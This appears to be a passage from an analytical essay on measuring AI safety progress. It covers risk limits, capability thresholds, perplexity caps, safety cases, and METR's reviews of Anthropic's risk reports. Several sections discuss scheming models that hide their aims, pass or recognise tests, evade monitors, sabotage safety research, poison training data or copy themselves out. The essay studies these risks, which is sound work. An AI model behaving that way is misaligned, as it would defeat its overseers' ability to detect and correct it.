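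The result depends heavily on how the analyst reads the experts' answers. If both experts are fully reliable and whatever probability they don't assign to catastrophe counts as evidence against it, Dempster's rule gives a belief and a plausibility of 4.2 percent. If that remaining probability represents ignorance instead, the belief is 32 percent and the plausibility is 100 percent.

The 4.2 percent figure is lower than both experts' answers because the method treats 50 percent as neutral, so an answer of 15 or 20 percent counts as evidence against catastrophe. If both experts had instead started at 1 percent and independently found evidence that raised their estimates to 15 and 20 percent, combining their evidence by ordinary probability theory would give 81 percent.

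Lohn admits that the different rules can give strange and varied results, and that experts have had less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability. The brief is meant mainly to help people think and talk about risk, with accuracy second. Lohn recommends that experts still be asked for a probability, but also how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe. Their answers would help readers interpret an estimate, but wouldn't give safety work a more reliable unit for measuring progress.

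### Progress when the risk is a range

The die also illustrates progress when nobody knows the exact risk. Suppose a star stands for a catastrophe, and someone files off the one visible star. Depending on the hidden sides, the chance of rolling a star was between 17 and 67 percent and is now between 0 and 50 percent. The ranges overlap a great deal, but the chance has fallen by exactly one sixth, or about 17 percentage points, whatever is on the hidden sides.

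Now suppose the star stays in place, but someone uncovers a hidden side and finds it blank. The range becomes 17 to 50 percent. Its upper end has fallen by as much as before, but only because we know more about the die, which hasn't changed. The upper end can therefore fall either because people have reduced the danger or because they have ruled some of it out.

Suppose estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe range from 1 to 30 percent before a safeguard and from 0.5 to 25 percent after it. These ranges alone don't show whether safety has improved, because one judge could have lowered their estimate from 30 to 0.5 percent while another raised theirs from 1 to 25 percent.

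| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Both think the safeguard helps | 1% → 0.5% | 30% → 25% |
| They disagree about whether it helps | 1% → 25% | 30% → 0.5% |

In the first case, both judges think the safeguard lowers the risk, by between 0.5 and 5 percentage points, or 17 to 50 percent of the baseline, so the overlap between the ranges doesn't matter. In the second case, one judge thinks the safeguard greatly increases the risk. If nobody recorded which estimates belong together, the change could range from a fall of 29.5 points to a rise of 24. If we picked a value uniformly at random from each range, the risk would be lower after the safeguard only 59 percent of the time.

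Requiring the ranges of estimates with and without a safeguard not to overlap would be far too strict. If estimates run from 1 to 30 percent, a safeguard that cut each one by the same proportion would have to remove more than 29/30 of the risk to bring the whole range below 1 percent. It makes more sense to calculate the change for each judge, or for each set of assumptions in a risk model, and report the range of changes. If every change is a reduction, the conclusion that the safeguard lowers risk holds, at least for the judges and assumptions included.

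The answer is less clear if the judges disagree about whether risk has fallen. Suppose the first judge's estimate falls from 1 to 0.5 percent, but the second's rises from 30 to 35 percent. The weighted average falls only if the first judge gets more than about 91 percent of the weight. Someone who cares most about the worst case would say that safety has got worse. No weighting is neutral, so whoever reports progress has to say how they weighted the judges.

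A range can also be precise enough for a decision but too wide to measure progress. In a comment on Marcus's essay, Aryeh Englander, a graduate student working on such estimates, suggests first finding the probabilities at which a decision would change. If a government would allow a project at any risk below 27 percent, it can now approve the project, because the whole range is below that limit with the safeguard in place. If the limit is 10 percent, the ranges before and after the safeguard both include it, so the decision is no easier, even if both judges agree the risk has fallen.

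### Which comparisons survive

The objection matters least for comparisons within one person's estimates or one risk model. Suppose a company can afford either a monitoring system that would halve the risk or a training method that would cut it by a fifth. From a baseline of 30 percent, the reductions are 15 and 6 percentage points. From a baseline of 1 percent, they are 0.5 and 0.2 points. The monitoring system reduces risk more in both cases, so the company doesn't need to know the baseline to choose between them. It does need good evidence for the estimates of a half and a fifth, because errors in those estimates, unlike errors in the baseline, don't cancel out.

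Claims about the total effect of safety work are harder to defend. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that AI has no clear baseline without mitigation, because customers want systems that do as they are told and companies would work on control anyway. It is hard to imagine the same AI systems with no safety work. The problem is much smaller for a single monitoring system, which a company can switch on or off.

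The objection rules out adding up percentage points from different sources. Suppose one judge has a baseline of 30 percent and credits the monitoring system with 15 points. Another has a baseline of 1 percent and credits DNA screening with 0.5 points. The sum is 15.5 points, but the second judge thinks there was only one point of risk to remove. Even if both judges agreed that each measure halves the remaining risk, the first would conclude that the two measures together remove 22.5 points and the second that they remove 0.75, so neither would accept 15.5.

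## Deriving capability thresholds from a risk limit

A model's danger depends on how capable it is and how well its safeguards work, so with a given set of safeguards, a limit on risk implies a limit on capability. The first step in deriving it is to choose a risk limit, the highest catastrophe probability or hazard rate the rule allows. The next is to estimate a risk curve, which gives the hazard at each level of capability with those safeguards. The capability threshold is the level at which the curve reaches the risk limit, and from there the rule requires stronger safeguards.

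### An invented curve

Suppose that a model scoring 150 on Epoch's capability index creates a hazard of 0.1 percent a year with today's safeguards, and that the hazard doubles with every 10 points. A regulator sets the risk limit at 0.4 percent a year.

| Index score | Yearly hazard with today's safeguards | Yearly hazard with a new safeguard that halves it |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 160 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
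| 170 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 180 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Today's threshold is 170, and the new safeguard moves it to 180. In general,

threshold = a + d × (log₂(L / h) + s)

where h is the hazard at index score a, L is the risk limit, d is the number of points per doubling and s is the number of halvings that new safeguards achieve.

A safeguard that halves the hazard therefore raises the capability threshold by 10 points, so safety and capability can be measured in the same unit. If a company's best model goes from 165 to 180 while safety work moves the threshold from 170 to 180, its margin shrinks from five points to zero. This margin is Carlsmith's gap between what a developer has built and what it could build safely, and the risk limit provides the fixed standard he said the gap needed.

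Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, cites Epoch's estimate that the leading models gain 16.6 points a year on this scale. On the invented curve, that growth would roughly triple the hazard each year, so safety work would have to remove about two thirds of the hazard annually to preserve the margin. Halving the hazard once would offset about seven months of capability growth.

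### When the curve is wrong

People who disagree about the level of risk can still agree on how many points the safeguard adds to the capability threshold. Suppose one forecaster estimates that the hazard at a score of 150 is 1 percent a year, and another estimates 0.01 percent. With a limit of 0.4 percent a year, their thresholds are 137 and 203. The first forecaster thinks the model is already well past the limit, while the second would allow more than three further years of progress at Epoch's rate. But both find that a safeguard that halves the hazard raises the threshold by 10 points, even though their estimates of the reduction in percentage points differ by a factor of 100.

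The threshold itself is much less robust. A tenfold error in the level of the curve moves the threshold by 33 points, or two years of progress, and errors of about that size are easy to make. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of eight, which corresponds to a 30-point difference in the threshold.

An error in the slope changes the value of the safeguard as well as the threshold.

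| Points per doubling of hazard | Threshold with today's safeguards | Threshold after a halving | Value of the halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 160 | 165 | 5 points |
| 10 | 170 | 180 | 10 points |
| 20 | 190 | 210 | 20 points |

The problem gets worse the further the limit is from the hazard of the models people have already studied. If the limit were 6.4 percent a year, the three thresholds with today's safeguards would be 180, 210 and 270.

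The hypothetical lab that replaced a model scoring 130 with one scoring 150 faced a much steeper curve. Without its safety team's work, the yearly probability of catastrophe would have risen from 0.001 to 0.1 percent, doubling about every three points if the rise was steady. With a limit of 0.01 percent a year, the lab's threshold would have been 140. The team raised the threshold to 147 by cutting sabotage attempts fivefold, but the new model still exceeded it by three points. On the flatter curve, the same fivefold cut would have raised the threshold by 23 points.

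The curve may not be smooth either. A model that can help with four of the five steps in building a weapon may add little danger until it can help with the fifth. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a year for scores up to 168 and 2 percent a year for higher scores. With a limit of 0.4 percent a year, the threshold is 168. A safeguard that halves the hazard still leaves it at 1 percent for scores above 168, so the threshold stays the same and a measure in capability points misses the reduction in risk.

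There is also no particular reason to expect a steady doubling on Epoch's index, because the size of its steps is arbitrary. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that a 2024 acceleration in both the index and time horizons may come from a shared measurement artefact. To fit a curve to an uneven scale, a regulator would need estimates of the hazard at many points along it.

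### What is known about the real curve

The May–June 2026 wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel provides two points, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of a global AI-related catastrophe under both slow and rapid AI progress. A catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while under rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

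| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The rise from 1 to 5 percent by 2050 is 2.35 doublings of the cumulative hazard. To get a slope from this, a regulator would need to know how far apart the two scenarios are on a capability index, but the scenarios describe abilities in words. The hazard doubles every 8.5 points if the scenarios are 20 points apart, and every 21 points if they are 50 apart.

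Even with that distance settled, many curves fit the estimates for the two scenarios. Halfway between the scenarios, the probability by 2050 would be 3 percent if it rose in a straight line and about 2.2 percent if it rose exponentially. If it jumped suddenly, it could be 1 or 5 percent, depending on whether the jump came after or before the halfway point.

The scenarios also differ in how fast AI progresses. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Some of the fivefold increase therefore comes from the speed of progress, and a world that reached the same capabilities 15 years later might face less risk. A risk curve also has to hold safeguards constant, and the forecasts don't. Some experts expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity,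 and the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

Different harms probably have different curves. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. That is an increase of 52 percent, or 0.6 doublings, far less than the increase in catastrophe probability.

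Other evidence is just as limited. The biosecurity panel attached yearly probabilities to named AI abilities, which is closer to what is required to set a threshold, but it covered only epidemics. SaferAI's experts gave estimates at five levels of AI ability, but only for losses from one kind of ransomware attack.

### How companies set thresholds

Companies have mostly set their capability thresholds without a risk curve. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 of them promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They could base these on estimates of risk, model capabilities or other factors. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) found that three companies had published frameworks with such thresholds (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), all based on capabilities. The companies seemed to consider mainly whether a capability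 could lead to large-scale harm, and much less how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may not get access to the model and society may strengthen its defences.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework v2* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. For each, OpenAI uses a threat model, an account of how severe harm could come about, to set a measurable threshold for when models "meaningfully" pose the risk. OpenAI promises not to deploy models above the threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework doesn't attach a probability to "meaningfully" or "sufficiently", so two readers could agree on every test result and still disagree on whether the safeguards were sufficient.

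In 2026 Abaluck criticised rules that take effect only when a model reaches a given ability. Such an ability may be a poor proxy for danger, and by the time tests detect it, the model may already have gained a more dangerous ability that nobody measured.

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from a risk limit. A company or regulator would first set the limit, then build risk models of the main ways a capability could lead to harm. It would use these models to identify the capability level at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit, and the safeguards that would keep the risk below it. The company would still make everyday decisions by testing capabilities, which is much easier than estimating risk.

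Starting from a risk limit helps a company treat different dangers consistently. A company that picks its biological and cyber thresholds separately may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to accept whatever level of risk it later estimates.

The limit has to cover all the dangers together. US regulators once allowed a rocket launch to pose a risk of 30 in a million from each of debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for the total. An AI company that applied a limit of 0.4 percent a year to each of four dangers would allow about 1.6 percent in all. To keep the total at 0.4 percent, it could give each danger a quarter of the limit, which would lower each capability threshold by 20 points if hazard doubles every 10 points.

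Other industries have no obvious risk limit to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. On the invented curve, going from one end of that range to the other would move the capability threshold by 166 points. Most regulators seem to have borrowed their limits from each other, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits.

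A limit on the risk that a company adds must also be measured against a baseline. Koessler and colleagues point out that if the baseline includes the models that rivals are expected to release, each company can justify reckless behaviour by pointing to the recklessness it expects of the others.

The paper recommends that risk limits should "inform" capability thresholds but not "determine" them, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. Suppose the hazard at a score of 150 could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year. With the 0.4 percent limit, the threshold could be anywhere from 154 to 187. A cautious regulator would choose 154, but if the central estimate of 0.1 percent were right, that choice would hold back about a year of progress unnecessarily. Choosing 187 could allow a hazard of nearly 4 percent a year if the 0.3 percent estimate were right.

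A company that exceeds a risk limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, instead of automatically stopping work. Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a capability threshold that the estimates suggest allows too much risk, if the capability is very beneficial or there is good reason to distrust the estimates. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it reopens the loophole that a limit set in advance was supposed to close, because a company that wants to release a model can usually find a reason to distrust an estimate.

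Companies would also be tempted to produce low estimates. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors judge separate stages of a biological attack, such as acquiring the agent and releasing it, which would make it harder for any one assessor to steer the total.

### Limits written directly in risk

A regulator could limit the risk directly instead of setting a capability threshold. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a rule that no company may incur more than 1 percent existential risk per month. Several outside assessors with the same access as a company's employees would estimate the company's risk for a coming period, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates.

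A limit of 1 percent a month allows a great deal of risk once it compounds over time and across companies. The table assumes that every company stays exactly at the limit and that their risks are independent.

| Companies | One month | One year | 18 months | 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 11% | 17% | 26% |
| Three | 3% | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| Six | 6% | 51% | 66% | 84% |

The 1 percent comes from the group's judgment that its regime could bring the risk of an irreversible AI takeover down to around 40 percent, spread over three companies and a takeoff of 18 months. But the regime is meant to slow companies down. If it stretched takeoff to 30 months and the three companies used their full allowance throughout, the risk would be 60 percent. Keeping it at 40 percent would require a limit of about 0.57 percent a month. The group expects the early months to be safer than the later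 ones, so it would set the maximum for any single month above the average.

The total risk that a limit allows depends on the number of companies as well as the number of months. If the limit applies to each company separately, every new competitor raises the total. A limit on the whole industry, like the one in Gan's model, would avoid this, but someone would then have to divide the allowance among the companies.

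The AI Futures Project itself calls the limit of 1 percent per month enormously high in one sense. US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. Spread over the 730 hours in a month, 1 percent is about 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome would be far worse. UK nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a one in 10,000 chance of death per year. If an AI takeover killed everyone, a company that stayed at the monthly limit for a year would expose each person to over a thousand times that risk.

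The group based its figure on how far it thought the United States could reduce the risk on its own while staying ahead of China. People could agree with that judgment of what is feasible and still think the resulting risk far too high to accept. Using Jones's value per life, and assuming takeover meant death, a month of one company's work at the risk limit would have to benefit each person by at least $100,000 to be worth the risk.

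A risk limit rewards any safeguard that works. Under a capability threshold, a company gains nothing by switching to a safer design that uses ten times as much computing power, unless the regulator raises the threshold in response. Under a risk limit, the switch lowers the company's estimated risk and gives it room to continue development. But because the limit covers only near-term risk, it gives companies much less reason to pay for safety research that will take years to help. It also works only if assessors can judge whether a company complies.

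Abaluck would replace most of the assessors' work with automated forecasts. In his proposal, several AI models from different developers have read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes. Each model separately forecasts the probability of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if the company carries on as planned. When the probability crosses a tripwire, the company has to pause frontier development while people carry out an extensive audit. The models also forecast the probability of disaster if development resumes, and the company can resume once that probability has stayed low for a fixed period.

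Because the models can repeat the forecasts often, the forecasts could reflect a failed safety test or a sudden jump in capability before anyone had updated a capability threshold. Companies would not know which models were evaluating them, which is meant to make collusion harder. The models would run in secure environments to protect trade secrets.

Abaluck doesn't set a level for the tripwire, but says that a 10 percent risk of extinction within a year would clearly require immediate action. A single company that used the AI Futures Project's full monthly allowance would create slightly more than a 10 percent risk of takeover in a year, and three companies would create a 30 percent risk. The comparison isn't exact, since a takeover need not kill everyone, but it shows how much two proposals for the same kind of rule can differ.

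When the tripwire goes off also depends on how the probabilities of different dangers are combined. Abaluck suggests that the headline number might be the highest of the separate probabilities. If five independent disasters each had a 2 percent probability, the headline would be 2 percent, although the chance of at least one would be 9.6 percent. A company could add more dangers without raising the number, as long as none had a probability above 2 percent.

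In June 2026 Abaluck found that the best AI models forecast about as well as the median member of the public in a forecasting test, and worse than superforecasters. He therefore wanted superforecasters to supplement the models until the models caught up. An AI model caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench the following month. But Abaluck also wants evidence that models with inside information can predict intermediate events better than prediction markets can. These events include smaller biosecurity failures and how much an AI speeds up the training of other models. Success on those questions would make the tripwire more credible, but it would not show whether a forecast of extinction should be 1 or 10 percent.

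### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit that requires no estimate of catastrophe probability. It uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token (a word or part of a word) as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for using the measure to compare developers and inform shared safety standards.

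*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects new transformative abilities when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

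Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve, and they want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not give a number for that limit or say who would enforce it.

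Loss is much easier to measure than catastrophe probability. An auditor can compute a model's loss on a fixed set of new text without relying on anyone's estimate of how likely humanity is to survive. Comparing labs' models is complicated because Anthropic's split words into more tokens than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the perplexity per token. Davidmanheim reports that OpenAI staff thought this would be easy to correct.

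In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and reward to solve problems and write code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the figures Kaplan used. The capability score in those figures is Anthropic's own.

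| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1's | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that o3 also had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o, despite scoring 22 points higher. If the hazard doubled with every 10 of those points, o3 would be more than four times as dangerous as GPT-4o, even though both models would be about equally close to the limit.

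Kaplan's next objection is that companies could stay within the limit by making the loss look worse without making the model weaker. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

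The history of OpenAI's models supports the complaint about reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss, though they were released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models.

Ivanov estimated the size of this gap from 19 models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, their scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year, 52 percent (uncertainty range 35 to 75 percent) of the rate at which the best such models improved overall. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. On the invented risk curve, the hazard would still double about every 17 months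 with the limit in force.

Companies would also keep learning how to train models while they waited below the limit, which Lorica mentions as another of Anthropic's concerns. Capability could therefore jump once the limit rose.

Perplexity does not show which abilities a model has at a given loss or how dangerous those abilities are. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki is also uncertain about the window from 0.68 to 0.7. A company can measure exactly when its model enters that window without knowing whether the hazard there is 0.1 or 10 percent a year.

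A loss figure also doesn't reflect safeguards. Two companies with the same loss would face the same limit, even if one had a monitoring system that halved the hazard. Under a risk limit and the invented curve, that company could go 10 points further. OpenAI's proposal accounts for safeguards through its milestones, but only as conditions that the industry has or has not met. A safeguard that removed a third of the hazard would not count if it fell short of the milestone.

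Kaplan suggests tracking three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Only the ability to evade monitoring bears directly on whether a safeguard still works. If tests showed that a new model could evade a monitor twice as often as its predecessor, the monitor's contribution to the threshold would have to shrink, even if the model's loss and general capability were unchanged.

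## Safety cases and company risk reports as claims about absolute risk

A risk limit is useful only if someone can show that a given model stays under it. In nuclear power and aviation, companies do this by writing a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough. The practice spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that companies could follow fixed design rules without thinking through everything that could go wrong.

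*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is what the company has to show. In the paper's example, the yearly probability that an AI system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million. The scope sets out who can use the system, with which safeguards, and how much it may improve before the company has to write a new case. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objective, and evidence such as test results supports those claims.

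A safety case for a weak model can simply argue that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe, so the risk is acceptable. The company still has to show that it has considered every relevant ability and that its tests would have detected any the model had. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Critics say safety cases can still give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

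### When the claim is a number

Suppose a company claims that the chance of catastrophe from its model over the next year is below 0.1 percent. Like any calculated probability, this figure has to account for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. Even if the risk is zero when the argument is sound, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the risk given a flaw must be below 0.1 percent. If the risk given a flaw is 2 percent, the company must be more than 95 percent sure that its argument is sound.

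The objective of a yearly risk below 1 in 10 million is far harder to meet. If the risk would be 1 in 1,000 when the safety argument is flawed, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 1 in 10,000, and nobody has that much confidence in tests of AI.

Buhl and colleagues want developers to state how confident they are in each claim. These doubts accumulate when the argument needs every claim to hold. If a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each of five claims, and errors in them are unrelated, there is a 77 percent chance that all five are true. The chance falls to 75 percent if no two claims are ever wrong together, and rises to 95 percent if they are always wrong together. To be at least 95 percent sure of the whole argument however the errors are related, the reviewer would need to be 99 percent sure of each claim.

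Separate arguments for the same conclusion can lower the chance that it is wrong, but they help less if they tend to fail together. Suppose a model is safe if it lacks dangerous abilities or if monitoring would stop it from using them. If the argument for each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 percent if the errors are independent, but 10 percent if they always occur together. The errors might well occur together, because a model that can hide its abilities from tests may also be able to hide its actions from a monitor.

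### From a few percent to a quarter of one percent

One AI safety researcher has argued that companies probably won't produce strong safety cases for the systems that most need them. If, within four years, a company builds AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work, the researcher gives it less than a 20 percent chance of making a "high-assurance" safety case. This might mean showing that the existential risk over the company's lifetime is below 0.25 percent, which the researcher guesses would be roughly acceptable if nobody were forcing the company to hurry. For comparison, about 0.2 percent of people under 50 in rich countries die each year.

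The main obstacle is scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims and behaves well until it has a chance to act on them. Developers can look for evidence of scheming in the system's design, in its behaviour, and in experiments with deliberately misaligned models. The researcher thinks there is perhaps a 15 percent chance that all of this evidence will look favourable. Even if it does, the researcher would still put the probability of scheming at about 3 percent.

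Bayes's rule shows how much more evidence the company would need. It is simplest to use odds, the probability that the model is scheming divided by the probability that it isn't:

new odds = old odds / likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the model is safe than if it is scheming. A probability of 3 percent means odds of 0.0309, and 0.25 percent means 0.00251. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 12.3, which the researcher rounds up to 13 to 1. This assumes every scheming model causes a catastrophe. If only half did, a ratio of about 6 to 1 would be enough.

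The required ratio depends heavily on the starting probability and the target.

| Probability of scheming before the new evidence | Ratio needed to reach 5% | To reach 1% | To reach 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 10% | 2.1 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 44 to 1 |
| 3% | None needed | 3.1 to 1 | 12.3 to 1 |

A single test would provide a ratio of 12.3 to 1 if safe models always passed it and scheming models passed only 8 percent of the time. Such a low pass rate would be hard to achieve, because a scheming model is trying to pass. Four weaker tests that each catch half of all scheming models would give 16 to 1 if their results were independent. If the same half of scheming models could recognise and pass all four tests, the ratio would be only 2 to 1, and the probability of scheming would still be 1.5 percent. If even one scheming model in ten could recognise and pass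 every test, no number of tests could bring the probability below 0.3 percent.

The company could instead argue that its monitoring and restrictions would stop the model from doing serious damage even if it were scheming. The researcher thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that a company could make a case for a tenfold reduction in risk this way and stay competitive. That would cut the risk from 3 percent to 0.3 percent, still just above the target. The researcher gives a fourfold reduction about a 75 percent chance, but it would leave the risk at 0.75 percent.

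A strong case would also have to rule out theft of the model by the most capable state hackers, and the researcher thinks no company is likely to manage this in time. Earlier AI systems could help with the work, adding the equivalent of six years of research on an optimistic estimate. But five of those years would come from systems that speed up research tenfold, and these systems would need their own safety cases.

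The researcher also distinguishes between an 80 percent chance that a system is safe and an 80 percent chance that a company can show it is safe. Suppose there are 100 possible futures in which a company builds such a model, and the model is safe in 80. If the company can't tell which future it is in and always releases the model, there is a catastrophe in the other 20. If it can recognise the 80 safe models, with a remaining risk of 0.25 percent each, and holds back the rest, the expected number of catastrophes falls to 0.2. The models are no safer in the second case, so the whole reduction depends on the company's willingness to hold one back.

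The researcher doubts that companies would pause long enough to produce a strong safety case, because that could take years and a company could lose its place at the frontier. The researcher thinks companies would probably continue even if they believed they were creating a 5 percent existential risk every year, and adds that a company more responsible than its rivals may do more good by continuing. Events since then partly support the prediction. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk, and that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic later delayed a training run, which shows that companies do sometimes slow down voluntarily, but the delay lasted weeks rather than the years a strong safety case could take.

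### What Anthropic means by "low"

Anthropic describes absolute risk in words instead of numbers. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of July 15, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. This is the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could misuse that access in ways that make serious harm more likely later. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, such as sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, or copying itself to computers outside the company's control.

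Anthropic's argument is structured much like a numerical risk model. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic considers how likely it is to exist, how much harm it would do, and how likely safeguards are to fail.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
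| Unknown and severe, in most situations | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and severe, only in some situations | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with existence | Low |

These verbal ratings leave the total risk very uncertain. Suppose that in the second row "very low" means 3 percent and "somewhat low" means 30 percent. If a model of this kind would always cause a catastrophe unless safeguards stopped it, the row adds 0.9 percent to the total risk. If the model would be capable of causing one only 1 percent of the time, the row adds 0.009 percent. Most of that hundredfold difference would come from the model's capability.

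Several of the ratings also depend on the same claim, that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If it is wrong, a clean record in testing means much less, and safeguards are also more likely to fail. Suppose the claim is 90 percent likely to be true. If it is true, there is a 1 percent chance of severe hidden misalignment and a 20 percent chance that safeguards fail to contain it. If it is false, those chances are 15 percent and 90 percent.

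The probability of misalignment that safeguards don't contain is then about 1.5 percent, almost all of it from the case where the claim is false. Averaging each factor before multiplying them would give only 0.65 percent. Anthropic lists stronger hidden abilities among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low" in six months. If the words mean 0.1 and 1 percent, the risk rose tenfold, and if they mean 1 and 2 percent, it doubled. Part of the change could also come from the definition, because the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described the threat differently, as "sabotage".

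In August, Anthropic rated the risk of AI automating research as "low", but with less confidence than in its earlier reports. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete tests no longer capture gains in ability.

### Why METR agreed

METR has several times accepted Anthropic's conclusion about risk while doubting parts of the argument for it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's deployed models "very low, but not fully negligible". METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low, partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited capabilities. In its March 2026 review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR questioned some of the reasoning and whether the tests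 for misalignment were sensitive enough.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

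METR's reviews of the other autonomy threat, automated R&D, followed a similar pattern. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the February edition did not adequately support its "very low" risk rating. In November, METR accepted the August edition's "low" rating in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

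### Low risk from weak models

A low catastrophe probability is not in itself a sign of safety progress. Any assessor would rate GPT-2 as very low risk, even though achieving that rating required no safety work.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model attempts a catastrophe during the year | 50% | 5% |
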